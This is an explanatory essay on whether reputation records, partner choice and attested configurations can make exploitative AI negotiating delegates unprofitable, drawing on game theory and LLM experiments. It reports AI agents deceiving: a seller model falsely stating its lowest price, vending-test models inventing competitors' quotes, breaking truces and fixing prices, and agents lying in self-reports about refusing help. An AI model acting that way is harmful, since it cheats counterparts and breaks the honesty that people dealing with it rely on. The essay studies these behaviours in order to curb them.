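# Reputation, partner choice and verifiable configuration as supports for cooperative AI delegates

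## What it takes for exploitative agents to be refused

AI agents, programs built on large language models that can carry out tasks with many steps, now bargain, buy and sell for people and firms. Some may earn more for their users by misleading the other side than by dealing fairly. Human markets partly solve this problem because cheats lose business once others learn what they are like. Whether AI agents could face the same discipline depends on reputation (what others know of an agent's past conduct), on partner choice (the ability to pick whom to deal with and to leave a bad partner for a better one), and on whether an outsider can verify how an agent is set up.

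In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 bargain over a loaf of bread in a simulation. The buyer could get the same bread elsewhere for $2.64 and the seller could sell it elsewhere for $1.32, so any price in between would leave both better off. Neither knew the other's limit. The buyer opened at $1.50 and the seller at $3.20. In the second round the seller wrote that $1.50 barely covered the flour and the time, although this was more than its true minimum. By the fourth round it claimed it could not go below $2.30, and the deal closed at that price. The seller gained 98 cents and the buyer 34 cents, whereas each would have gained 66 cents at the halfway price of $1.98.

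In a real market, each of these agents would be a *delegate*, an AI agent that negotiates or transacts on someone's behalf. The bakery would be the seller's *principal*, the person or firm a delegate acts for. Anthropic, which supplies the model, would be the *provider*. The shopper and the shopper's own delegate would be the bakery's *counterparts*. These parties can have different goals and information. The bakery may never have asked for a lie. The prompts in the experiment gave each agent a persona, a price limit and the rules of the bargaining, but no instruction to deceive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal across organisations, calls this the specification-execution gap. A principal may have committed to fair dealing, but whether the commitment holds depends on how the delegate reads the situation.

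Much of the seller's conduct was ordinary haggling. Asking $3.20 for a loaf it would sell for $1.32 was greedy, but it didn't deceive the buyer about any fact. The buyer also bargained hard, opening more than a dollar below its limit, and told no lies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another language model grade the agents' conduct on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 a misleading but technically true claim, 2 withholding information without misleading anyone, and 4 full helpfulness even against one's own interest. The buyer scored 2 and the seller 0. An *exploitative agent* is a delegate that gains for its principal by deceiving, cheating or taking unfair advantage of counterparts, so the boundary on this scale lies somewhere between 1 and 2. A *prosocial agent* also serves its principal, but gives weight to counterparts' interests and keeps its word.

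What counts as exploitation is partly a matter of convention. Many human negotiators would call a false "lowest price" a bluff, and such claims may do little damage where everyone is skeptical of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes clearer cases: agents that claim to have finished work they did not finish, agents that build trust over many dealings and defect when the stakes are highest, and strong agents that find a flaw in a weaker one and build a strategy around it.

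### Why fair delegates might lose custom

A principal who looks only at results will prefer a delegate that earns 98 cents to one that earns 66. If enough principals choose this way, providers of fair delegates will lose customers, and they can either leave the market or make their delegates less fair.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a version of this worry. People meet strangers once and act through an AI. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves its user free to cheat, and each side sees which kind the other has chosen before acting. In Ao and Wu's illustrative payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two cheats get 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Some people are selfish, and others like to cooperate if they expect cooperation in return. The moral AI helps this second group at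 first, because it lets them trust each other without knowing each other's motives. But selfish people never adopt it, and they get 5 when they meet someone who has. Ao and Wu then let the more successful type of person become more common. The share of willing cooperators falls towards one in six if it starts above that, and use of the moral AI falls towards zero.

That result depends on cheating being profitable, and the experimental evidence for this is mixed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, using its own bargaining profit as the reward. When the trained seller knew the buyer's limit but the buyer did not know the seller's, the average price rose by 35 to 47 percent of the gap between the two limits, depending on the training method, and the seller's honesty score fell by 0.44 to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price exceeded what the buyer would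 have paid elsewhere. Untrained models gained much less from dishonesty. Across five of them, sellers who knew both limits misled their buyers but took only 28 to 42 percent of the available gain.

Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses, and it has recorded a good deal of misconduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes, broke 11 truces with rivals and paid out only $8.54 in refunds. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, behaved better and earned less, but gullibility may explain its lower earnings just as well as honesty. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Deception returned in a later model, Claude Fable 5, which Andon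 Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes lying to a supplier about a cheaper rival. It was also the only one of three competing models to start fixing prices. Delegates do not always gain at the other side's expense. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu et al. (2026) gave people an AI delegate for a multi-party negotiation, and those who did without it gained slightly more on average (0.218) than those who used it (0.201).

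So exploitation pays in some settings and not in others. That is enough reason to worry, because principals who compare earnings will notice where it pays. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on cooperation, expects dishonesty to grow as people hand more of their dealings to AI delegates, in part because current systems tend to do whatever their users ask.

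### Refusal as the remedy

The proposed remedy is that counterparts refuse to deal with exploitative agents. In the bread example, suppose a misleading delegate always clears 98 cents a loaf and an honest one clears 66. If both start with the same number of willing customers, the misleading delegate earns more until it has lost about a third of its own. Occasional refusals by a few careful shoppers would therefore not change which delegate earns more.

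Buyers in the training experiment already refused some offers. When neither side knew the other's limit, the profit-trained sellers pushed prices up sharply but earned less overall than untrained ones, presumably because so many bargains ended without a deal. But those buyers were refusing a price, and the remedy requires the harder step of refusing an *agent* because of what it has done to others or is disposed to do, even when its offer looks acceptable.

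Ao and Wu extend their model to let either person decline to play after seeing which AI the other side uses. Both then receive an *outside option*, which is what a party gets if it walks away from a deal. In one equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice), everyone uses the moral AI and declines to play with anyone who does not. Selfish people adopt it too, because they would otherwise be shut out, and everyone earns 3. The model also has equilibria in which selfish people keep their advantage, and it does not determine which one a population ends up in, so refusal can protect fair delegates in this model but is not guaranteed to.

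### The donation game

The *donation game* shows why fair dealing needs outside support. In this game, one party can give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount b. For example, a delegate selling a used pump might know that it leaks. Mentioning the leak lowers the price by 1 and saves the buyer 2 in repairs, so the buyer gains 3 (b). The two sides together gain 2, but the delegate's principal loses 1 (c).

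If two parties each decide whether to help the other, one party's payoff looks like this:

| | The other helps | The other does not help |
|---|---|---|
| You help | 2 | −1 |
| You do not help | 3 | 0 |

In both columns, not helping yields exactly 1 more than helping, because it saves the cost of helping. It is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does or is expected to do. Two parties who both reason this way get 0 each, when they could have had 2 by helping each other. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* treats this game as a simplified prisoner's dilemma, and the same reasoning holds whenever b > c > 0.

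A helper can recover the lost 1 only through something that happens later, and a one-off encounter between anonymous parties has no later consequences. Playing many rounds does not change this by itself. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an endless series of donation games in which no pair meets twice. If only the two parties to an encounter see what the donor did, the only equilibrium is that nobody ever helps. When language models were told to pursue their own interest and had no way to pass on news about each other, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8 percent of the time and GPT-4o Mini 36 percent. The paper also shows that if agents care enough about future rewards, a public record or truthful gossip makes *indirect reciprocity* possible, which means helping or refusing someone because of how they treated others.

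The bread sale fits this game only loosely. The seller's false minimum price moved money from the buyer to the seller but left the total gain at $1.32. b exceeds c only if the victim loses more than the exploiter gains, as happens with a concealed leak. Failed bargains also destroy value. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyer and seller together for profit, the pair closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14 percent of what was available.

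### Three things a counterpart might know

Before bargaining, the shopper's delegate might ask how the bakery's delegate has treated earlier customers. This is a question about reputation, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines as a public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. The paper distinguishes reputation from trust, the private threshold that each party sets for a particular task. The same record may therefore be good enough for buying bread but not a house. A high score from a handful of sales is also weaker evidence than the same score from thousands.

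An agent might also ask what its counterpart is running now. An agent's *configuration* is the model version, instructions, tools and memory that make up the deployed system. An *attestation* is a signed statement by a person, organisation or device that something about an agent is true. It could state, for example, that the bakery's delegate runs a certain model under instructions that forbid false claims about cost. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that work across organisations, requires that outsiders be able to check both the model and the prompt, because behaviour depends on both. Information about configuration can be available even for an agent with no history, but it can go out of date as soon as the provider or the principal changes something. A reputation can go out of date in the same way, because a year of honest sales under one model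 is weak evidence about its replacement.

It also matters who is responsible for the agent if something goes wrong, and a technical identifier only partly settles this. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) notes that registering an agent under ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, makes it addressable without making it trustworthy. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that a visible identity may have no lasting tie to any person or firm that others could sue, suspend or shun. A named principal gives a cheated buyer someone to pursue, but the name alone is not enough to predict how the delegate will behave.

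### Conditions for effective refusal

For refusal to make exploitation unprofitable, several things have to be true together.

1. Counterparts can recognise the agent. They need to connect the delegate in front of them with a past record or an attested configuration, and to know that the connection still holds.
2. Somebody can notice the harm. The shopper's delegate knew only that the bakery's minimum lay somewhere between $1.20 and $2.35. A claimed floor of $2.30 fell inside that range, and nothing in the conversation exposed it.
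3. The exploiter cannot easily fake its record or shed it. Faking may involve *Sybil identities*, many identities that one party secretly runs, often to produce false ratings. Shedding a record is called *whitewashing*: the exploiter drops an identity with a bad history and returns under a new one. Gatta and colleagues point out that if a new identity is cheap and a good name is quick to rebuild, losing the old one is a small punishment.
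4. The counterpart has somewhere else to go. In Ao and Wu's model, if walking away leaves a person worse off than being cheated, declining never pays and the right to decline changes nothing.
5. Refusing pays the one who refuses. An available alternative does not ensure this, because the alternative may be worse than the exploiter's offer.

That last condition is harder to meet in trade than in the donation game. A donor who refuses to help a known exploiter saves 1, but a trader who refuses a deal usually gives something up. The shopper who rejects the bread at $2.30 can buy it elsewhere for $2.64, so refusing costs 34 cents. Most of the benefit goes to strangers whom the bakery's delegate would have misled next, which makes refusal a donation game of its own. If a second bakery with an honest delegate sells the same loaf at $1.98, the shopper saves 32 cents by switching, and self-interest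 is enough reason to refuse.

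## How a record of conduct toward others can make cooperation pay

When a delegate tells a buyer about a leaking pump, its principal loses 1 (the cost, c) and the buyer gains 3 (the benefit, b). Nothing in that sale repays the principal's cost. Future counterparts can repay it if they use a record of the delegate's past conduct to treat it according to how it treated others. Whether the repayment is large enough depends on how likely the delegate is to have a future counterpart and how likely that counterpart is to know what it did.

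### The threshold

Suppose every agent helps its partner unless it knows that the partner refused to help when it last had the chance. Agents alternate between giving and receiving help and never meet the same partner twice. After each round, another follows with probability w, in which case the new partner knows the agent's record with probability q.

An agent that refuses to help saves c at once. In the next round, if there is one, it is on the receiving end, and a partner that knows about the refusal will refuse in turn. The agent then goes without b. Its expected loss is w × q × b, so helping pays when

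w × q × b > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, helping is the better choice when q is above about 0.37. If half of all partners know the record (q = 0.5), the expected loss is 1.35, which is greater than c. If only 30 percent know it, the loss is 0.81, and refusing is better.

When another round is certain, w equals 1 and the condition becomes q > c/b, meaning that the chance of knowing a partner's reputation must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who set out the mathematics of indirect reciprocity in 1998, gave the condition in this form. The bread example has the same structure. Misleading a buyer earned the seller an extra 32 cents and a refusal would cost it 98 cents, so honesty earns more if misleading buyers would lose the seller more than 32/98, or about a third, of its customers.

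Zhu and colleagues derive a matching condition for agents that play forever but value each round at a fraction γ (the discount factor) of the one before. If everyone can see every action, cooperation can be an equilibrium when γ is at least c/b. This is the same inequality with q set to 1 and γ in place of w. In their proof, an agent that refuses to help once is never helped again. The minimum γ is still no lower than with a memory of one step, because the agent loses b at every turn but also stops incurring c.

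People can easily overestimate q because it depends on several events all happening. The victim has to notice the harm and report it, and the next partner has to look up the report and believe it. Suppose victims notice 60 percent of harms and report 70 percent of those they notice, and 80 percent of later partners consult the record and trust it. Each figure looks reasonable, but multiplying them gives a q of about 0.34, which is below break-even in the example.

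### Why refusing a cheat can look like cheating

The rule above needs a way to turn conduct into a reputation. Nowak and Sigmund used *image scoring*, in which helping raises an agent's score and refusing lowers it, whoever the partner is.

This causes trouble when an honest delegate meets a known cheat. Refusing to help saves the delegate 1, but observers mark the refusal against it, and at q = 0.5 it can expect to lose 1.35 in the next round, so it does better to help. Changing the numbers does not remove the problem, because refusing a cheat leaves the delegate worse off exactly when w × q × b > c, which is also the condition that makes helping worthwhile. Once image scores are known widely enough to discipline cheats, self-interested agents therefore have no reason to refuse them. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses from 2001 and 2003 that found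 image scoring unstable, meaning that other strategies can spread in a population that uses it.

The repair is to take the partner's reputation into account. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, compare four rules of this general kind, which researchers call social norms. All four count helping a good partner as good and refusing one as bad. They differ in how an observer judges conduct toward a partner with a bad name:

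| Norm | Helping a bad partner is | Refusing a bad partner is |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Under simple standing or stern judging, the honest delegate can refuse to cooperate with the cheat, save 1 and keep its good reputation. Shunning is worse than image scoring, because an agent that meets a cheat gets a bad reputation whatever it does.

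Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa, in *How Should We Define Goodness?* (2004), searched systematically through norms that can also consider the donor's own reputation. They found eight that keep cooperation stable, known as the leading eight, which include simple standing and stern judging. Under all eight, a good agent that refuses to help a bad one keeps its good name, and an agent with a bad name can recover by helping someone good.

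A record that only counts the deals a delegate declined or abandoned would therefore penalise delegates that avoid cheats. A useful record has to show whom the delegate turned away and what others knew about that party at the time.

### When observers disagree

Standing works only if observers agree about who deserved refusal. Suppose delegate A saw B conceal a leak and refuses to deal with B. Delegate C missed the incident and still rates B as good. As far as C can tell, A refused a good partner, so C marks A as bad and refuses it next time. Delegate D, which rates A as good, then marks C as bad for that refusal, so one missed observation has damaged the reputations of two honest delegates. Pires and Santos call this the punishment dilemma, in which observers who don't know the reason for a punishment treat it as a new offence.

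Even small error rates can start this. If each observer misreads 5 percent of what it sees, two observers of the same act disagree about 9.5 percent of the time, and each disagreement can lead to others.

Christian Hilbe and colleagues found in *Indirect Reciprocity with Private, Noisy, and Incomplete Information* (2018) that most of the leading eight stop being stable once agents keep private opinions and sometimes misperceive what others did. Even where one of the eight took hold, cooperation could drop considerably when errors were common. The norms that fix the flaws in image scoring therefore depend on something close to a shared record.

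AI agents might help to supply a shared record of conduct, since many copies of an agent can draw on the same database. Pires and Santos model a population of people who play donation games with each other and sometimes with an AI agent. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only those they consider good. People gradually imitate whichever strategy earns more, while the AI agent's strategy stays fixed. Under most of the norms for judging who is good, a small share of encounters with the AI agent is enough to raise cooperation, because people come to agree more closely on who is a defector.

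The result is purely mathematical and involved no human subjects. It assumes that all copies of the AI agent agree perfectly, so they also share any mistake about someone's reputation. More importantly for delegates, Pires and Santos assume that people judge the AI agent only by whether it helped, which amounts to image scoring. They base this on earlier research suggesting that people judge other people largely by their intentions and machines by their actions. If real customers judge this way, a delegate that turns away a cheat may get no credit for its reasons.

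### Whether language models respond to the incentive

Zhu and colleagues tested these ideas with ALIGN, a system in which language-model agents gossip about each other. Only the donor and recipient see what the donor did, but the recipient then posts a public message about it. If recipients report truthfully, gossip supports cooperation when γ is at least c/b, the same condition as under full visibility.

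In the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues construct, recipients report truthfully, but a recipient's earnings don't depend on what it writes, so it has no incentive either to lie or to be honest. If writing the report lowered its payoff even slightly, it would do better to write nothing.

In the experiments, nine agents running the same model played 36 rounds with b = 5 and c = 1. Their prompts described them as self-interested, rational and far-sighted. After each round the recipient wrote a message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Zhu and colleagues ran each version five times. In most versions the agents believed the game would go on indefinitely, and in one they knew when it would end. With these payoffs c/b is 0.2, so theory allows help when γ is 0.5 or 0.99 but not when it is 0.1. It also predicts no help without gossip or when agents know which round is last.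 The table gives the percentage of occasions on which agents helped.

| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 1 | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 4 | 36 | 69 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 52 | 65 | 73 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0 | 27 | 90 | 94 | 0 |
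| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 24 | 1 | 94 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 50 | 62 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 |

The first two models follow the theory closely, helping only when a good reputation benefits them. GPT-4o Mini almost always helps once there is gossip, even when it has nothing to gain, so its good behaviour is poor evidence that incentives work. All of these models are well behind the current frontier. If stronger reasoning brings conduct closer to the theory, as Zhu and colleagues argue, newer models should respond more to reputation and also be quicker to take advantage when their reputation isn't at stake.

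Among other help, the prompts advised the agents on how to check whether a one-time deviation would benefit them. Without that advice, DeepSeek in reasoning mode still cooperated fully, but Kimi-K2's cooperation fell from 73 to 46 percent. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written gossip with a single 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention for what the digits meant.

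### Defectors and liars

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that never helped and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as reports accumulated. In another test, two colluding agents refused to help anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders, because they compared the public reports with their own experience.

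Letting donors also post their own account of what they had done was a milder change, but it did more damage. DeepSeek in reasoning mode kept helping and told the truth every time. But Qwen3's rate of helping fell from 69 percent to zero, and only 36 percent of its reports were true. Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 94 to 15 percent, and Kimi-K2's from 73 to 22. One Qwen3 agent reasoned that its victim would report the refusal truthfully, but that later partners might not know which of two conflicting reports to believe. The victims' reports were as available as before, so the harm came from adding the donors' accounts. Many real marketplaces similarly let sellers reply to reviews.

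### Whether fair sellers earn more

Zhu and colleagues also built a market with six sellers and six buyers. A buyer could order a customised product for 3 or a standard one for 1, or buy nothing. A high-quality product cost the seller 1 to make, and a low-quality one cost nothing. A high-quality customised product left the seller with 2 and the buyer with 3. If the seller delivered low quality instead, it kept 3 and the buyer gained nothing. Buyers posted reviews after each sale.

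With DeepSeek in reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 percent. Buyers responded by ordering customised products 95 percent of the time, up from 8 percent, and sellers' average profit rose from 1.06 to 1.91. With Kimi-K2, quality also reached 99 percent, but buyers ordered customised products only 38 percent of the time. Sellers were paying for quality that most buyers did not trust them to deliver, and their average profit fell from 1.05 to 0.76.

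Reviews raised buyers' earnings with all eight models. They raised sellers' earnings with four and lowered them with the other four, though some of these differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Reputation may therefore not always make fair dealing pay. It can improve sellers' conduct and still leave them worse off if buyers are slow to reward a good record with better orders.

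### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on the same social dilemmas under several mechanisms. It proves that each mechanism can sustain cooperation in theory. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, the mechanism can make that outcome an equilibrium too. In practice, the mechanisms performed very differently. On the scale below, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation.

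| Mechanism | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with longer history | Agents see a new partner's past dealings and those of its former partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, with short history | Agents see only the partner's own recent dealings | 0.321 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet repeatedly | 0.587 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them, under a plan they know in advance | 0.695 |
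| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.801 |

Reputation performed worst of the mechanisms, and giving agents more history made it perform even worse. This result fits poorly with the theory of standing, in which agents need information about former partners to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra detail became clutter. Agents have to interpret a history, whereas a contract states what each action will cost. In their written reasoning, agents expressed uncertainty about other players far more often under reputation than under any other mechanism.

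The contrast with ALIGN's high cooperation rates probably has several causes. In CoopEval's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating player gives up 1 point to give the other player 2, so c/b is 0.5 rather than 0.2, and a good reputation has to bring more benefit to make cooperation worthwhile. CoopEval also mixed different models, while each ALIGN population ran on one. ALIGN's agents told each other in words what they thought of an action. CoopEval's agents saw histories but had no way to agree on a norm for judging them, and Tewolde suggests that this may also help explain the low scores. He cautions that the ranking applies to these particular implementations and might change with others.

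A contract that fines a seller for hiding a leak is useful only if somebody discovers the leak and can collect the fine, and a mediator is useful only if both sides trust it. Reputation can work between parties who have neither an enforceable contract nor a mediator they both trust, which is a reason to keep trying to improve it.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from a system called RepuNet. Twenty agents running GPT-4o mini, some of them prosocial from the start, rated each other in words and on a scale from −1 to 1. They could also gossip and cut ties with partners they distrusted. Over the last five rounds, they cooperated 93 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with 9 percent without the system. In an investment game, the rates were 98 percent with the system and 17 percent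 without it.

These figures are weaker evidence for indirect reciprocity than they seem. When Ren and colleagues removed gossip and left each agent with only its own experience of others, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was still 90 percent. Most of the effect therefore came from agents remembering how partners had treated *them* and dropping the bad ones. This protects parties who meet repeatedly, but it doesn't help a shopper dealing with a bakery for the first time.

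### Whether agents learn to protect a good name

Agents that reason well can work out the value of a good reputation from a description of the game. Others would have to acquire the habit of maintaining one through training, or through competition that removes agents without that habit.

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early competitive experiment in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents played a donation game over ten generations. The higher-earning half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their strategies. According to the summary by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation grew with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not grow reliably with Gemini 1.5 and declined with GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues add that the design cannot separate the effect of selection from drift in how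 models rewrite strategies. In their own experiment, on arithmetic rather than cooperation, average accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent over 25 rounds even when they replaced agents at random, without selection, although with ten runs this could have been chance.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by letting the models that earned more become more common. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the one model that sometimes cooperated died out, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose to 0.99 or higher. Competition can therefore favour cooperative agents or eliminate them, depending on the rules they interact under.

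Training an agent to account for its reputation is hard. An action changes the agent's reputation, which changes how later partners behave and eventually what the agent earns. Ordinary trial-and-error learning struggles to connect the action to those later earnings. Lin and colleagues placed a single learning agent in a population that judged it by simple standing or stern judging. When the task called for telling good partners from bad, four existing training methods produced agents that behaved the same way toward everyone. In their own method, the learner estimates from public observations how others respond to reputations, then calculates how changing its conduct would affect its earnings. The learner earned 99 percent of what was possible under full cooperation.

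A provider that uses standard methods to train delegates to maximize profit may therefore produce agents that ignore their reputations, even in a market where reputation matters. The experiment doesn't show how a cooperative population would form, because the other agents' norms were fixed from the start. Lin and colleagues' learner also chooses how to rate others, and its training rewards ratings that raise its own earnings, whether or not they are accurate.

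### Objections

If nobody bases their decisions on reputation, helping lowers an agent's own payoff and a good reputation brings no benefit. Universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium however good the records are, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments, most models still reached high cooperation from a blank record, without any agent being instructed to be generous. But Qwen3's average of 69 percent had a standard error of 24 points over five runs, so some runs must have ended near full cooperation and others near none, as one would expect with two stable outcomes. Lin and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues in which learning agents did not begin to cooperate on their own. They needed either some partners with fixed strategies or an extra reward built into their training. A market might likewise need to start with a group of fair dealers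 whom others can profitably join.

A known last round also undermines cooperation, because nobody has a reputation left to protect in that round and self-interested agents refuse to help. Everyone can foresee this, which removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first round. In ALIGN, announcing the end brought cooperation to 2 percent or less in six of the eight models. Markets rarely have a known end, and for an established firm the chance of further business, w, captures what matters. But w is close to zero for a seller about to close or an account opened for a single large fraud, so a record gives them little reason to cooperate.

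The games are also much simpler than trade. Victims in the games see exactly what their partner did, even in ALIGN's market, where buyers learn the quality of every product. The shopper in the bread example never found out that the seller's stated lowest price was false, so would have had nothing to report.

Every temptation in the donation game is also the same size, while real delegates handle both small and large deals. In the example with q = 0.5, a cheat loses 1.35 when the record reaches back one step, which will not deter a delegate that stands to gain 5 from one deception. Longer memory deters somewhat larger frauds, because the expected loss rises to about 2.84 if a single refusal counts against an agent permanently and its later deals are ordinary. But a delegate could still build a good reputation on small sales and then cheat on a large one.

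## Outside options and market power

The donation game pairs agents at random. An agent can help its partner or refuse, but it can't look for a better one. Traders usually can, and what they could get elsewhere affects both how much a cheat can demand of them and whether they are better off refusing.

Biologists have studied this in other species since Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed *biological market theory* in two papers published in 1994 and 1995. In these markets, organisms trade goods or services, such as nectar for pollination, and at least some of them can choose their partners. Potential partners compete by offering more or asking for less, so supply and demand set the terms of cooperation, as Noë (2016) explains in *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?* Cécile Fruteau and colleagues tested this on wild vervet monkeys in 2009. They made one low-ranking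 female the only monkey able to open a container of food, and the others groomed her more. When a second female gained the same ability, the first received less grooming.

Earlier models of cooperation mostly assumed that neither of two partners could leave, so a wronged party could only retaliate. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, point out that leaving affects the deserted partner in much the same way as retaliation. For the wronged party, however, retaliating takes effort and brings no immediate return, while leaving can bring a better partner. Traders who look for the best deal will therefore avoid cheats they recognise, without intending to discipline them.

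### Cleaner fish with and without rivals

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish that visit its territory. It prefers their protective mucus, but eating the mucus harms them. Noë reports that one cleaner can have more than 2,000 of these encounters a day, so it has many chances to cheat by eating mucus.

Some clients of the cleaner wrasse live near a single cleaner, while others roam past several. Redouan Bshary and colleagues found in field studies that a roaming client often switches to another cleaner after a bad experience, while a client with only one cleaner in reach tends to chase the cleaner instead. When a roaming client and a resident one arrive at the same time, the cleaner usually serves the roaming one first.

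Chasing has some effect. In a 2005 experiment, Bshary and Alexandra Grutter offered cleaners two foods on a plate attached to a lever. Whenever a cleaner took the food it preferred, the plate either chased it or moved out of reach. After six learning trials, the cleaners ate more of the food they liked less. Clients without a choice can therefore still discipline a cleaner, but they have to do the chasing themselves and still wait longer for service.

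### Equal options and equal shares

In their 2011 paper *The Evolution of Fairness in a Biological Market*, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard used partner choice to explain why people so often divide gains equally. In a simplified version of their argument, two people can share $10 if they agree on a split. A coin flip decides who proposes the split. The other person, the responder, can accept it or pay to look for a new partner, and another coin flip then decides the roles. Since the responder is equally likely to have either role next time, the next encounter is worth $5 on average. If searching costs $1, the responder should refuse anything below $4. As searching gets cheaper, the lowest acceptable offer approaches half.

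The argument fails if the roles never change. Suppose one person always responds and everyone else offers $2. A responder who leaves gets $2 minus the $1 search cost, so the responder accepts any offer above $1. Other proposers can reason the same way, and the going offer falls towards zero.

Debove, André and Baumard studied how the effect of partner choice depends on outside options in *Partner Choice Creates Fairness in Humans* (2015), using a behavioural experiment, simulations and a mathematical model. In all three, partner choice led to equal division only when the two sides had equal outside options.

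A shopper's delegate always buys and a bakery's delegate always sells, so there is little reason to expect them to split the gains equally. An unequal split isn't in itself exploitation if the seller has bargained honestly. The buyer's outside option determines how much a dishonest seller can take before the buyer walks away.

### When a buyer walks away

Suppose a buyer values an item at $100. A fair seller asks $60, while an exploiter asks $75 and justifies the price with a false claim about its costs. The buyer would gain $25 by buying from the exploiter and $40 by buying from the fair seller, minus any fees and the dollar value of the time and delay involved in switching. The buyer therefore switches only if those deductions total less than $15.

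An exploiter that can estimate the buyer's switching cost will price just below $60 plus that cost. If switching costs $5, it can charge almost $65, and if switching costs $30, almost $90. With no rival seller, the buyer accepts anything under $100. Even proof that the seller lied doesn't change this, because the buyer is still better off buying than going without.

The buyer may also be unsure whether the next seller is any better. If a share p of the other sellers is fair and trying each one costs s, the expected saving from another try is p × $15, and the buyer leaves only if s is less than that. If half of them are fair, the most the buyer would pay to try another seller falls from $15 to $7.50. A reliable record of conduct helps even if it doesn't deter unfair conduct, because it lets the buyer go straight to a fair seller.

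### Why cheap search may not be enough

Noë describes cases where searching for a new partner takes too much effort for either side to switch. If cooperation is still profitable, they have to stay together and rely on retaliation. Software can search far more easily than people can, so one might expect delegates to remove this problem.

A 1971 result by the economist Peter Diamond is a reason for caution. In his model, buyers learn a seller's price only by visiting, and each further visit costs something. Suppose every seller asks $60 and another visit costs $1. A seller that raises its price to $60.90 keeps its visitors, because they would have to spend $1 to save 90 cents. Every other seller can do the same, and then all of them can raise their prices again. Prices stop rising only at $100, which is what a monopolist would charge. They reach the same level even if another visit costs one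 cent.

Kenneth Burdett and Kenneth Judd showed in 1983 that competition returns if some buyers see two or more prices before they commit. Software delegates have an advantage here because they can ask a hundred sellers for quotes at once.

But buyers can't tell from a price quote whether a seller will conceal a leak. If they learn how honest a seller is only once they are dealing with it, they know as little about honesty beforehand as Diamond's buyers know about price, and a seller gains no customers by being more honest than the rest. Records that a delegate can read before it approaches any seller would let it compare sellers on honesty, as quotes let it compare them on price.

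### Who pays for refusal

Once switching costs more than $15, refusal becomes partly a public good, because the refuser pays for it and other buyers share the benefit.

If switching costs $18, a buyer who refuses ends up $3 worse off than one who gives in. The exploiter has 100 potential buyers and pays $40 for each item. At the fair price of $60, it would earn $20 a sale, or $2,000 in total. At $75 it earns $35 a sale, so it does better by exploiting until 43 buyers refuse. Those 43 would lose $129 between them. If the exploiter then returned to the fair price, the 100 buyers would save $1,500 on the next round of sales. But each buyer would rather have 43 others refuse, and if only 30 do, they lose $90 between them while the exploiter still earns more by charging $75.

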